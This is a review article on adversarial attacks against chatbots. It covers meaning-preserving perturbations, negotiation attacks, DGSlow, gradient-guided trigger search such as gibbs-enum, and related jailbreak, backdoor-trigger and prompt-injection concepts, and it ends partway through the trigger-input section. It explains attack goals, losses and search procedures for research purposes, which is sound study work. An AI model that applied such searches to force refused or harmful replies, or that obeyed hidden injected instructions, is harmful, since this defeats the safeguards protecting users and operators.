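# Adversarial attacks on dialogue systems: triggers, universal perturbations and their limits

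## What counts as an attack on a dialogue system

A dialogue system, or chatbot, is a program that replies to a user's messages in natural language. In *Chatbot Security and Privacy in the Age of Personal Assistants*, Ye and Li count both Siri and the help window on a shop's home page as chatbots. An adversarial attack on a chatbot is an input designed to make it reply badly, for example with a false answer, an insult, or advice that its makers trained it to withhold. People can write such inputs by hand, but most of the attacks discussed here come from a search program, which tries many candidate inputs, scores each by how close it brings the chatbot to the unwanted reply, and keeps the best.

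The idea of adversarial attacks came from computer vision, where researchers found in 2013 that changes too small to notice in an image could make a classifier mislabel it. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, credit Jia and Liang with the first such attack on a neural network for text, made in 2017 against a reading-comprehension system. Work on chatbots followed within a year.

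### From a conversation to a reply

A chatbot first splits the conversation into tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a single character, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Besides the user's last message, the conversation usually includes earlier turns and, in current systems, instructions from the developer, called the system prompt. The model receives all of this as one long sequence.

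From that sequence the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence, until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply. For a conversation x and a reply y of T tokens, the probability of the whole reply is therefore a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

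Each token depends on the ones before it, so the opening words of a reply have a strong hold on the rest.

The two common ways of picking a token are greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one, and sampling, which draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. If a model gives "fine" a probability of 0.6 and "tired" 0.3 as the first word after "How are you?", greedy decoding opens with "fine" every time, while sampling opens with "tired" about three times in ten. The choice matters for judging an attack because an input gives the same result every time under greedy decoding, while under sampling an unwanted reply with a probability of only 1% has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a hundred tries.

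Researchers have attacked three generations of dialogue systems. The first were recurrent sequence-to-sequence models, which developers trained from scratch on collections of conversations. Zhang and colleagues describe these models as having an encoder network that compresses the incoming message into a vector and a decoder network that produces the reply from it. The second were pretrained dialogue models such as DialoGPT, which Microsoft researchers released in 2019 after further training GPT-2, a general language model, on Reddit threads. DialoGPT was far more fluent than the recurrent models but had not been trained to refuse anything.

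Aligned chatbots, the third generation, do have that training. According to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, developers usually train a base model to predict the next token of raw internet text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of ideal answers, then collect human comparisons between replies and use them to reward the replies people prefer. This last stage, preference optimization, discourages harmful replies, but attackers can still try to recover the underlying capabilities. An attack on an aligned chatbot has to get past a refusal, whereas an attack on a sequence-to-sequence model only had to find an input that produced an ugly sentence. Some models are much harder to break than others. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) deliberately includes both models reputed to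 be easy to break, such as Vicuna, and harder ones, such as Llama 2.

### What the search program works with

A search needs a score, which is normally a loss that measures how far the model's output is from a wanted output. For a dialogue attack, the natural loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the reply the attacker wants. If that reply has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the whole reply has probability 0.01 and a loss of about 4.6. If a different input raises the last probability to 0.4, the loss drops to about 3.2. The search has then made progress, even though the chatbot may still be giving a harmless reply.

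The search uses the gradient, which shows how quickly, and in which direction, the loss changes when each number in the input changes slightly. If the gradient at one coordinate of an embedding is 2, lowering that coordinate by 0.01 lowers the loss by roughly 0.02. Developers train a model using gradients with respect to its parameters. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses the same back-propagation algorithm to compute the gradient with respect to the input.

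An attacker with white-box access can see the model's parameters and gradients, as anyone who downloads Llama 2 can. A customer who can only send messages to a company's server and read the replies has black-box access. The line between the two is not sharp. NIST points out that query access varies, since some services also return token probabilities or let the user adjust the sampling. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) call black-box attacks more practical, but regard safety against white-box attackers as the property worth having.

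Two measurements recur in the results. Perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, measures how unlikely a text is under a language model. The three-token reply above has a perplexity of about 4.6 (close to its loss only by coincidence), while a junk string whose tokens each have a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a perplexity of 10,000. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful, so 30 harmful replies in 100 attempts give an ASR of 30%. If the same requests draw 12 harmful replies without a trigger, the change in attack success rate (ΔASR) is 18 percentage points. Researchers who use this measure set negative values to zero.

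Whether an attack succeeded may be judged by a word list, a classifier, another language model or a person, and the measured success rate is only as reliable as those judgments. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, the researchers generated 100 suffixes for each harmful request, 10,000 per model, and used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to classify which attempts had worked.

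### Why image attacks do not carry over to text

The best-known image attack needs one line. Given an image x with correct label y, the fast gradient sign method computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

where L is the loss and ε a small constant. Every pixel moves by at most ε in whichever direction makes the classifier more wrong. Xu and colleagues reproduce the standard illustration, in which a panda with invisible noise added becomes, to the classifier, a gibbon.

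A pixel's brightness can change slightly, from 130 to 131, but a token such as "cat" can't be changed by a similarly small amount. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) identifies two difficulties: there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two sentences, and it is impossible to take a gradient with respect to a discrete symbol. Changing the embeddings instead doesn't solve the problem because the shifted vector generally matches no word, as Zhang and colleagues note.

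Attackers can use the gradient to choose which swap to try. HotFlip, a method from 2017, picks the most damaging single-letter replacement this way. In an example from Xu and colleagues, it changes one letter in a news sentence about Soweto, and a classifier's label for the sentence switches from world news, with 57% confidence, to science and technology, with 95% confidence. Attackers need some sort of guidance for longer inputs, because a sequence of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁹⁴ possible values.

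Another obstacle is that people can see a changed character or word, and a spelling checker may correct it before the model receives it. The survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) concludes that imperceptible changes like those that fool image classifiers hardly exist in language. There are some exceptions. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) lists attacks that use invisible characters, and others that use letters from other alphabets that look identical to the originals on screen.

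The hardest part of defining an attack on a dialogue system is deciding whether an edit preserves the input's meaning. Deleting one negation reverses a sentence, whereas changing a few pixels in a picture of a cat doesn't turn it into a different animal. A chatbot that answers "I am allergic to penicillin" and "I am not allergic to penicillin" differently is working correctly. Roth and colleagues give a borderline case in which an attack on an English-to-German translator changed "over 100F" to "over 102F", and the translation contained "22C". The output is plainly wrong, but the edit changed what the sentence said, so a strict rule about preserving meaning would disqualify it.

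Researchers rely on proxies to judge whether an altered message is still equivalent to the original: edit counts, embedding similarity, grammar checkers and perplexity limits. *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (2022) sorts text attacks by whether they try to preserve appearance or meaning. None of these proxies guarantees that a human reader would consider the two messages equivalent, which is a reason for caution about any success rate for small changes.

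Much of the work on attacking large language models no longer involves hiding changes to the input. According to *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), attacks on these models mainly exploit weaknesses in how they handle meaning, syntax and context. Many attacks have no original message to stay close to.

### How surveys classify the attacks

Zhang and colleagues sorted text attacks by the attacker's access, the application, the type of goal, the size of the unit changed and the kind of network under attack. Roth and colleagues thought this made attacks look more different than they are, since two algorithms in separate categories may differ in one replaceable part. They classified the parts instead. Every attack in their scheme, which builds on the framework behind a software library named TextAttack, has a goal, a set of permitted transformations, a search method and a set of constraints.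 Their own survey covers only attacks that modify an existing text, but the same terms describe the other attacks on chatbots well enough:

| Attack | Goal | What the search may change | Usual constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | A worse or different reply to one message | A few characters or words of that message | The meaning stays the same for a human reader |
| Trigger input | A chosen kind of reply | The whole input | Often only length; sometimes low perplexity |
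| Universal trigger | The same effect on many inputs | One fixed token sequence, attached to each input | Often only length; sometimes low perplexity |

The largest classification so far is by Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, a preprint from the security company Palo Alto Networks. They extracted 2,521 distinct attacks from 932 papers and sorted them by the attacker's goal and the layer of defence the attack bypasses. They also found that Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a gradient-guided search for adversarial suffixes, appears under 29 different names across 376 papers, which can make results hard to compare.

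The counts are a fair guide to where researchers have put their effort, but a less reliable guide to how many attacks exist. A language model did 95% of the sorting, and a human check of 200 cases found it 92% accurate. Coverage looks weaker. The collection included only 8 of the 26 in-scope attack papers that an independent survey cited, although the taxonomy covered all the techniques in the missing papers.

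### Four kinds of failure

Attacks vary most in their goals. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) formulates three goals as optimization problems over a perturbation δ. The formulas also fit text-only chatbots if adding δ is taken to mean editing tokens.

An attacker's simplest goal is to make the system give a wrong reply. The attacker maximises the loss L(F(x + δ), y_true), where F is the model and y_true the correct output. This works for tasks that have a correct output, such as reading comprehension. Jia and Liang inserted a distracting sentence into the paragraphs that reading-comprehension systems had to answer questions about, and the average score of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%. Open conversation has no y_true because, as Xu and colleagues point out, many replies to a remark may be appropriate. Researchers who study chatbots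 therefore test whether the reply changes when it shouldn't, or fails to change when it should.

An attack that seeks an abusive or forbidden reply has a different target, because any reply in that class will do. Jain and colleagues express this as maximising the probability that the output contains harmful content. This requires no reference answer, but someone has to define which replies count as harmful, and in practice the judge does. The typical harmful reply is an insult from an older chatbot or compliance with a dangerous request from an aligned one.

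Sometimes the attacker wants one particular reply, which may well also be abusive. The problem is then to minimise L(F(x + δ), y_target) for a sentence y_target written in advance. He and Glass had this aim in 2018, in the first search for trigger inputs to a dialogue model. This goal differs from others because a near miss counts as a failure, unless the researcher accepts any sentence with the same meaning.

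The last failure is a reply that may be correct but is needlessly long and takes too much computation. Ye and Li describe a crude version in which many infected computers ask a chatbot to tell a story and direct the replies to a victim, clogging the victim's connection. Iyer and colleagues cite later, more efficient published attacks that multiply the number of generated tokens by 46 and the waiting time by 100. Yet they found attacks on availability in only 49 of the papers they reviewed, compared with 712 for jailbreaks, and none of the six public benchmarks they examined tests for the problem. There is therefore less evidence about needlessly long replies than about forbidden ones, but the small number of papers does not show that the risk is low.

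### Triggers that someone planted, and other neighbours

The word "trigger" has two uses that are easy to confuse. One is the backdoor trigger, which an attacker plants during training. In the typical case, according to Ye and Li, an attacker distributes a doctored pretrained model, a developer builds it into a chatbot, and the chatbot behaves normally until a message contains the secret phrase. NIST adds that a planted phrase can work as a universal jailbreak and that some backdoors survive later fine-tuning and safety training.

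This report covers triggers that arise as a side effect of ordinary training, in models nobody has tampered with, and that no one knows about until a search finds them. An attacker can also plant a trigger by tampering with a model or its training data. From outside, the two kinds look the same, since in both cases a strange string produces a bad reply. Checking where a model and its training data came from protects only against planted triggers.

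Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after less than 24 hours on Twitter. The episode falls outside the subject of this report because Tay kept learning from its users, so their messages changed the system itself. NIST classifies the episode as poisoning of training data.

In this report, prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that the system reads on a user's behalf. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page, and the page's owner has hidden an instruction in it to do some long, pointless task first. The assistant may obey, because instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection and compares it to SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form. Triggers and injections can overlap, because "trigger" refers to how the attacker obtained the text and "injection" to how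 it reached the model. For example, an attacker could find a token sequence by search and then place it on that web page.

A hand-written jailbreak gets past a chatbot's refusals by persuasion or trickery, such as asking it to play a character who has no rules. NIST traces such jailbreaks to two weaknesses. Some exploit conflicts between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to be safe. Others put a request into a form, such as an encoding or a rare language, that the model can process but its safety training did not cover.

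A jailbreak is defined by its purpose, so an adversarial suffix that defeats refusals is also a jailbreak. The survey *SoK* (2026) separates jailbreaks generated by algorithms from those built mainly on human-designed rules, and token-level attacks from prompt-level ones. The first distinction has blurred because researchers now use one language model to write and revise readable jailbreaks against another, while a third scores the results. This process is also a search program, and it falls within the subject of this report when it produces triggers.

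### Who supplies the input, and who gets hurt

In security research, a threat model is a set of assumptions about an attacker's aims, knowledge and access. In most work on chatbot triggers, the person who types the attack also reads the reply, an arrangement that NIST calls a direct prompting attack. This makes the threat model awkward, because it is reasonable to ask who the victim is when a user gets a chatbot to swear at them.

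The victim of an attack on a dialogue system is often a third party. A user who extracts usable instructions for a crime has not yet harmed anyone but may be about to, and NIST treats this "misuse enablement" as a separate attacker goal. Attacks can also harm the operator. An attacker may extract a confidential system prompt, run up the operator's bill by prompting endless replies or, where the chatbot controls other software, make it run database commands of the attacker's choosing. Attacks that slow the service down also affect other customers.

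Some experiments have no victim and use the attack to probe what the model can produce. The result is then more worrying if a real user could type the same input without intending an attack, which is much more likely with a sentence that reads like normal conversation than with twenty tokens of gibberish.

Assumptions about an attacker's access deserve the same scepticism. Iyer and colleagues cite a study of 271 industrial practitioners which found that academic work often gives attackers more access than they would have in reality. Universal triggers weaken that objection somewhat, because one person can find a trigger and another can use it. A specialist with white-box access to one model can publish a string for anyone to paste into another, provided that the string transfers between them.

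A small change to a message is harder to classify as an attack, because the user may have meant no harm. Xu and colleagues describe work by Belinkov and Bisk, who found in 2017 that natural misspellings disrupted translation systems, as deliberately scrambled letters did. A person who mistypes a word perturbs the input unintentionally and is also the one who gets the worse reply.

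## Small changes to a user's message

Some attacks change a few words in a message that a person wrote. *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (Niu and Bansal, 2018) uses such edits to look for two opposite faults in chatbots that compose their own replies. An over-sensitive chatbot changes its reply when the meaning of the message hasn't changed, and an over-stable one gives the same reply when the meaning has.

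### Over-sensitivity and over-stability

Niu and Bansal took most of their messages from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, a million two-person conversations in which people help each other with the Ubuntu operating system. They tested two recurrent models: VHRED, a sequence-to-sequence model, and Reranking-RL, which they trained with an extra penalty for dull, generic replies.

Niu and Bansal used five kinds of edit meant to preserve a message's meaning. They swapped neighbouring words, dropped common words such as "the", replaced words using a database of paraphrases, rewrote whole sentences with a neural paraphraser, and introduced grammar errors. They also used two kinds meant to change the meaning, which negated the first verb or replaced a word with its antonym, such as "install" with "uninstall".

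The F1 score measures how closely the technical verbs ("download") and technical nouns ("root") in a chatbot's reply match those in a human's reply. It combines the share of the chatbot's terms that are in the human reply with the share of the human's terms that the chatbot produced. Each table cell gives F1 for verbs and then for nouns, out of 100.

| Edit | VHRED | Reranking-RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.94, 3.52 | 5.67, 3.73 |
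| Neighbouring words swapped | 6.10, 3.42 | 5.49, 3.56 |
| Common words dropped | 5.49, 3.44 | 5.51, 4.09 |
| Paraphrases from a database | 5.38, 3.18 | 5.28, 3.07 |
| Neural paraphrase | 4.25, 2.48 | 4.47, 2.63 |
| Grammar errors | 5.60, 3.09 | 5.33, 3.25 |
| Negation | 6.06, 3.42 | 5.61, 3.79 |
| Antonym | 5.85, 3.56 | 5.68, 3.70 |

The neural paraphraser caused the largest drop, cutting VHRED's score for verbs by 28%. Its paraphrases were also unreliable. Human raters gave them an average of 3.26 out of 5, and one turned a request for ideas on how to fix something into "you don't know about options to fix?". Some of the drop may therefore be a correct response to messages whose meaning had changed.

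Negation and antonyms didn't significantly change either model's scores, which Niu and Bansal took as proof of over-stability. The scores alone are weak evidence, because a model that scores 6 out of 100 rarely matches the human reply, and its replies could change completely and still score about 6. Niu and Bansal also compared the replies before and after each edit, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. VHRED's replies scored 0.69 after negation and 0.71 after word swaps. The replies did change, but negating a message changed them about as much as putting a few of its words in the wrong order.

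Individual cases are more convincing. When told to reinstall a boot loader, VHRED replied that it had a Windows XP partition and wanted to install Ubuntu on it. It gave the same reply, word for word, when told not to reinstall the boot loader. Niu and Bansal required only a different reply to the negated message, not a good one, because that message might leave the chatbot with nothing to do. An apology that it couldn't help would have been enough.

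Niu and Bansal's clearest evidence of over-stability comes from a task in which two bots, each with a private list, must chat or guess entries to find the one that appears on both lists. A model named DynoNet completed 94% of these tasks. When Niu and Bansal replaced everything the bots said with random words, it still completed 82%, because the bots could keep guessing. When they randomized everything except the names of schools, companies and so on, it completed 95%, so it was evidently using only the names.

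None of these experiments used a program to search for harmful edits. Niu and Bansal applied their edits without looking at the model's output, so the results measure the average effect of ordinary noise. A deliberate attacker could probably do more damage.

### A negotiation scored by its outcome

Cheng, Wei and Hsieh (2019), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Dialogue Systems*, used a search but no reference replies. They attacked a 2017 negotiating agent that divides a few books, hats and balls with a partner. Each side has its own private values for the items, worth 10 points in total. The two sides talk for up to ten turns, then each reports the agreed division. If the reports conflict, both score zero. Cheng and colleagues measured an attack by the attacker's score minus the victim's, which can range from −10 to 10.

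The attacker can only send messages and can't change the victim's values or sentences. In the black-box setting, Cheng and colleagues trained an attacking agent by reinforcement learning, with its lead over the victim as the reward. This agent composes whole sentences freely rather than making small changes to existing ones. The white-box attacks are closer to small changes, since they replace two words in the sentence an ordinary negotiating agent would have said next.

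The main white-box attack, called the reactive attack, looks for a sentence x̂ that minimises

max{ Z(o′) − max_{o ∈ Ō} Z(o), −κ }

Here Z(o) is the score that the victim's decision network gives a division o, o′ is the division it would otherwise have chosen, and Ō is the set of divisions in which the attacker does better than the victim. The loss drops below zero once one of those divisions outranks o′, and the constant κ stops the search from pushing the loss much lower. The sentence must also make the victim end the negotiation at once, so the search only accepts words that make the closing token the victim's most probable next token. To find the edit, the program blanks out each word in turn, picks the position where this lowers the loss most, and tries every word in the vocabulary there.

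In a preemptive attack, the victim replies once more before the attacker closes the deal. In the combined attack, the attacker tries both methods at every turn and says something ordinary if neither works. Cheng and colleagues ran each attack on 2,000 random scenarios, against one agent trained only to imitate people and another trained further by reinforcement learning (RL).

| Attack | Access | Lead over imitation agent | Lead over RL agent |
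|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary RL agent) | – | 2.68 | 0.05 |
| Sentence reused from another dialogue | Black-box | −0.13 | −1.19 |
| Attacker trained by RL | Black-box | 4.25 | 2.32 |
| Preemptive | White-box | 2.81 | 0.77 |
| Reactive | White-box | 5.40 | 4.95 |
| Combined | White-box | 5.83 | 5.78 |

Access to the victim's parameters gained the attacker about 3.5 points against the RL agent. The abstract reports that the agent's lead fell from 2.68 to −5.76, but the 2.68 is its lead over the weaker imitation agent. Before the attack, it was roughly level with an opponent like itself.

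The set-up also makes the attacks look more effective than they are, because Cheng and colleagues let the attacker claim whatever the victim didn't, so every negotiation ended in agreement. Without an attack, two RL agents agreed only 76% of the time. In one sample dialogue the attacker said "i need the balls and fine book", and the victim closed the negotiation and took nothing, which gave the attacker all 10 points. An ordinary partner would have had to guess that the victim had taken nothing. Otherwise the deal would have failed and both would have scored zero.

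The reused sentences failed because item values and earlier turns differ so much between dialogues. Successful attacks on this agent are mostly specific to one conversation.

### DGSlow: longer and less relevant replies

Casual conversation has no items to divide, as a negotiation might, so an attacker needs another measure of damage. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *White-Box Multi-Objective Adversarial Attack on Dialogue Generation* that a small edit has little effect on the reply, because the attacker can edit only the latest message and the chatbot also reads the unchanged conversation before it. They noticed that edits that made replies longer also tended to make them less relevant, and built an attack, DGSlow, that aims for both effects.

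DGSlow minimises two losses:

L_ll = Σₜ log p(rₜ | persona, history, message, r₁ … rₜ₋₁)

L_stop = L_eos + β · max(0, ε − ρ)

The first term is the log-probability of a reference reply r, so lowering it moves the chatbot away from a reply known to be suitable. The second contains L_eos, which falls as the token that ends the reply becomes less likely, so lowering it keeps the chatbot writing. The remaining term penalises an edited message if ρ, the cosine similarity between its sentence embedding and that of the original, is below a threshold ε of 0.7.

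The two losses can conflict, so DGSlow weights their gradients to look for a compromise at which neither loss can fall further without the other rising. The combined gradient shows which words matter most, and BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, proposes 50 substitutes for each. DGSlow discards antonyms, sentences with new grammar errors, and sentences below the similarity threshold. It ranks the rest by the length of the reply divided by the summed probabilities of the reference tokens. A shorter reply can therefore rank higher if the reference tokens are less probable. A 20-token reply with a sum of 1 scores 20, while a 30-token reply with a sum of 3 scores 10.

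In early rounds, the program keeps the highest-ranked candidates. In later rounds, it may choose at random if the candidates are still close to the original message, so that the search doesn't get stuck. After five rounds, it has changed at most five words.

Li and colleagues attacked small versions of three pretrained models, DialoGPT, BART and T5, the largest with 139 million parameters. They used 100 conversations from each of four collections: Blended Skill Talk, PersonaChat, ConvAI2 and EmpatheticDialogues. Attack success rates ranged from 48% for BART on Blended Skill Talk to 98% for BART on EmpatheticDialogues. Replies grew to at most about two and a half times their original length, from about 15 tokens to 39 for T5 on EmpatheticDialogues. That is a nuisance, but far smaller than the 46-fold increases from other attacks that Iyer and colleagues cite.

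The success rates depend on a very lenient definition. An attack counts as successful if the edited message passes the similarity threshold and the reply's average score on three measures of word overlap with the reference falls by any amount, even if the reply doesn't get longer. Li and colleagues also tried a version that picked candidates at random but still used gradients to choose which words to replace. Against BART, it succeeded in 61% of cases on PersonaChat and 52% on EmpatheticDialogues, compared with 97% and 98% for full DGSlow. The search clearly helps, but around half of the successes on those two datasets need very little of it.

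This also affects the transfer results. Li and colleagues took messages altered to attack one model and gave them to the other two, using EmpatheticDialogues:

| Model tested | Messages built on | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | BART | 55.8% |
| DialoGPT | T5 | 47.5% |
| BART | DialoGPT | 67.3% |
| BART | T5 | 63.9% |
| T5 | DialoGPT | 47.3% |
| T5 | BART | 52.5% |

They call this strong transferability. For BART, the one model with a figure for random choice, the transferred messages beat random choice by only 12 to 15 percentage points.

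### When a different reply is not a worse one

One of the sample attacks in the DGSlow paper shows the trouble with judging replies by word overlap. A user describes cooking salmon with rosemary, butter and lemon. The chatbot normally replies that it isn't a big fish fan, although it said earlier in the conversation that it loved fish. After DGSlow edits the user's message, the chatbot replies that the meal sounds wonderful, asks about side dishes and mentions asparagus. Li and colleagues present this as a successful attack, although most people would prefer the second reply.

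A reference reply is only one of many suitable replies. *DRE* (2025), a paper on automatic dialogue evaluation, uses datasets that list five suitable replies to each conversation. For example, a teacher who says she enjoys having someone's daughter in class might add that the girl is brilliant or that she behaves well, and these two replies share hardly any words. The datasets also include five unsuitable replies per conversation that deliberately reuse words from the conversation, because a scorer that counts shared words can mistake them for good ones.

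Yu and Rieser (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Visual Dialog*, measured how much difference this makes in a more restricted setting. The ten models they tested answer questions about a picture by ranking 100 candidate answers, and the attack replaces a word of the question with a synonym. The attack usually counts as successful if the top answer is no longer the reference answer. Replacing "pets" with "animals" in one question changed the top answer from "No pets or people" to "No", which hardly counts as an error. Yu and Rieser therefore also scored the rankings using human ratings of each candidate's relevance. One attack cut a model's accuracy by 12.9% but its relevance-based score by only 7.3%.

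Crowd workers also reviewed 198 altered questions, three workers per question, and judged whether the original answer was still right. By majority vote it was right for 86.4%, wrong for 8.1% and uncertain for the rest, so some of the failures were real. For example, changing "color" to "colour" in a question about a plane changed the model's answer from "White" to "Not sure".

An invented exchange shows how much results can differ under the three main studies' criteria. A customer asks a shop's chatbot, "Can I buy the bike for £90?", and it normally answers, "Yes, £90 is fine. You can collect the bike tomorrow." In this example, the recorded human reply is identical to the chatbot's, and every edit below passes DGSlow's similarity check.

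In the first case, the customer writes "Could I get the bicycle for £90?" and the chatbot answers "Deal! I'll keep it behind the till for you." In the second, the customer writes "I don't want to buy the bike for £90" and the chatbot gives its usual reply. In the third, a search replaces two words of the original question with odd ones, and the chatbot gives its usual reply with the price changed to £60.

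| Case | Niu and Bansal: key terms | Cheng and colleagues: the deal | Li and colleagues: word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, same sale in new words | Over-sensitive | No harm | Attack succeeded |
| Negation, same reply | Over-stable | No harm, since the price is the same | Attack failed |
| Two odd words, £30 off | No fault, unless prices are key terms | Attack succeeded | Attack succeeded |

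A shopkeeper would be happy with the paraphrase and annoyed by the other two, but no column matches that judgement. Word overlap does particularly badly because it falls far more for the harmless paraphrase than for the £30 mistake. The negotiated outcome comes closer, but it misses the problem of a customer being sold a bike against their will, because it measures the price and not whether the customer wanted the deal. The section on testing covers how well automatic scorers perform in general.

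### Altered messages since 2025

Recent work on task-oriented systems mostly avoids the problem by checking whether the system completed the task. These systems are usually agents, language models that can operate other software. In τ-bench, a widely used test, one language model plays a customer who wants to change a flight or an order, and the agent must handle the request by calling tools while following the company's policy. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, points out that τ-bench still contains tasks that are impossible or have no single correct result, so checking outcomes also introduces errors.

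Current models cope with rewording much better than VHRED did, at least on some tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that when the user's instructions are rephrased naturally, most frontier models lose very little accuracy on τ-bench, but several drop sharply on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. The paper's explanation is that τ-bench leaves an agent few valid sequences of actions, so an agent that slightly misreads the instructions often still takes the right one.

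*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tolerance in 21 mostly small models on 199 single-turn requests. Typos and paraphrases reduced accuracy by less than 5%, compared with roughly 40% for misleading tool descriptions and 30% for errors while a tool was running.

Leaving something out of the message is more harmful. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten current models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, removing, adding or falsifying information in one place at a time: the user's message, the written procedures, the earlier context or the tool descriptions. Every model did worse on both benchmarks, with average relative losses of 22% and 26%. In the five models with detailed results on Toolathlon, which tests long tasks across several applications, removing information from the user's message did far more damage than any other combination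 of change and place. With only 25 tasks per benchmark, the rankings of individual models are uncertain, but this gap was large.

The agent could still complete these tasks by asking for what was missing, which a simulated user would then supply. It should therefore have responded to the edit with a question, and an agent that carried on as before was showing over-stability. Xu, Han and colleagues also read 30 failures of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, across all the types of edit, and found that it rarely questioned the altered information. Agents that did recover could use far more tokens. For another model, Hunyuan-3-High, the average successful run used 73% more tokens under altered inputs, but the median hardly changed, so a few very long runs account for the increase. DGSlow was designed to cause this kind of waste, whereas here it came from ordinary mistakes and omissions.

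These benchmarks use realistic edits generated by language models or fixed rules, and none of them searches for the most damaging edit to a message. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how well current models would resist an attack like DGSlow.

Researchers have also moved from single messages to whole conversations. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) splits complete instructions into two to eight pieces and reveals them one turn at a time. Splitting an instruction in two was enough to make the models tested much less reliable, although their best performance fell only slightly. The full request was unchanged, so the models were over-sensitive to how it was spread across turns. *EVA-Bench* (2026) extends the idea to speech by varying a simulated caller's accent, behaviour and background noise.

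Other tests leave the original message unchanged and pressure the chatbot in later ones. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) follows nine models through up to eight further messages, which range from mild doubt to strong social pressure. It uses questions from academic subjects and analyses only conversations in which the model's first answer was correct. This avoids the problem of judging replies when many are acceptable, since a model that abandons a correct answer has clearly got worse, but it works only for questions that have a correct answer.

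## Trigger inputs for a chosen reply

An attacker who doesn't need to stay close to an original message can search all possible inputs. In *Detecting Egregious Responses in Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, He and Glass (2018) searched this way to find out whether any input would make a well-trained chatbot say something it should never say. They called such an input a trigger input. Their example is an assistant that learned from high-quality data, yet answers a question by calling the user stupid and refusing to help. No message makes that reply acceptable, so nobody has to judge whether an edit preserved the message's meaning.

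### Models and target replies

He and Glass trained small recurrent models on three collections: the Ubuntu corpus that Niu and Bansal also used, Switchboard (recorded telephone conversations on assigned topics) and OpenSubtitles (film subtitles). People in the first two are mostly friendly, whereas film characters often insult and threaten each other. For each collection, they trained one model whose decoder receives only the encoder's final state, and another with attention, which gives the decoder access to every word of the input. The input was only the previous sentence, cut to 15 words.

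He and Glass fixed the target replies in advance. Their malicious list has 1,000 targets, but they built it by adding openings such as "oh" and "well" to 200 basic sentences, so many targets are near-copies of each other. Their normal list has 500 sentences that the models had produced, which must therefore have triggers, so it tests whether the search works. Their random list has 500 strings of up to eight common words in no particular order, and it tests whether a trigger can force any reply at all.

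### Why the continuous version failed

He and Glass first tried to avoid the problem of discrete words by treating the input as continuous numbers, as in an image attack. They started from random embeddings for the Ubuntu attention model and adjusted them by gradient descent. The model then produced 95% of the normal targets and 7.2% of the malicious ones under greedy decoding, but the embeddings didn't correspond to real words.

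He and Glass then worked with one-hot vectors, which represent a word as a list of zeros with a single 1 at that word's place in the vocabulary. They added a penalty that pushed each vector towards this form during the search, and the success rates fell to 63.4% and 1.7%. When they replaced each vector with the word at its largest entry, both rates fell to 0%.

On the normal list, the vectors had been very close to one-hot before this last step, but the small differences accumulated as the encoder read the sentence and changed its final internal state enough to produce a completely different reply. Most of the new replies were bland. One input that had made the model refuse support now produced "i think you can set".

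### The gibbs-enum search

He and Glass therefore wrote a search, gibbs-enum, that uses only real words at every step. For a target reply y of m tokens and an input x of n words, it minimises

L(x; y) = −(1/m) Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x) + λ R(x)

R(x) = −(1/n) Σₜ log P_LM(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

The first part of L is the average loss per token of the chosen reply. R measures how unusual the input is under a separate language model trained on the same conversations. Setting λ to 1 makes the search favour inputs that a user might plausibly type, while setting it to 0 allows any input.

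The search starts from random words, or from a sentence sampled from the language model if the input has to be plausible. It changes one position at a time and keeps the rest of the input fixed. The gradient gives a rough estimate of how much each replacement would lower the loss, and the program shortlists the best 100. It then runs the chatbot on each one and keeps a replacement only if the exact loss falls. It sweeps through all the positions repeatedly until a sweep brings no improvement, or for at most 50 sweeps. He and Glass ran the search from ten random starts for each target and kept the best result.

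With the shortlist, one sweep of a 15-word input needs 1,500 exact checks, compared with 450,000 if the program tried every word in a 30,000-word vocabulary. The program also gives very little weight to reply tokens that are already probable enough, so it concentrates on raising the probability of the rest.

With greedy decoding, gibbs-enum found triggers for 65% of the targets on the normal list for the Ubuntu model without attention, and 82.8% for the model with attention. Every target on this list has a trigger, so the search missed some that exist, and it may also have missed some for targets on the malicious list. For the other two collections, He and Glass required only that each token of the reply be probable enough, and the search succeeded for at least 99.4% of normal targets.

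### What counts as a hit

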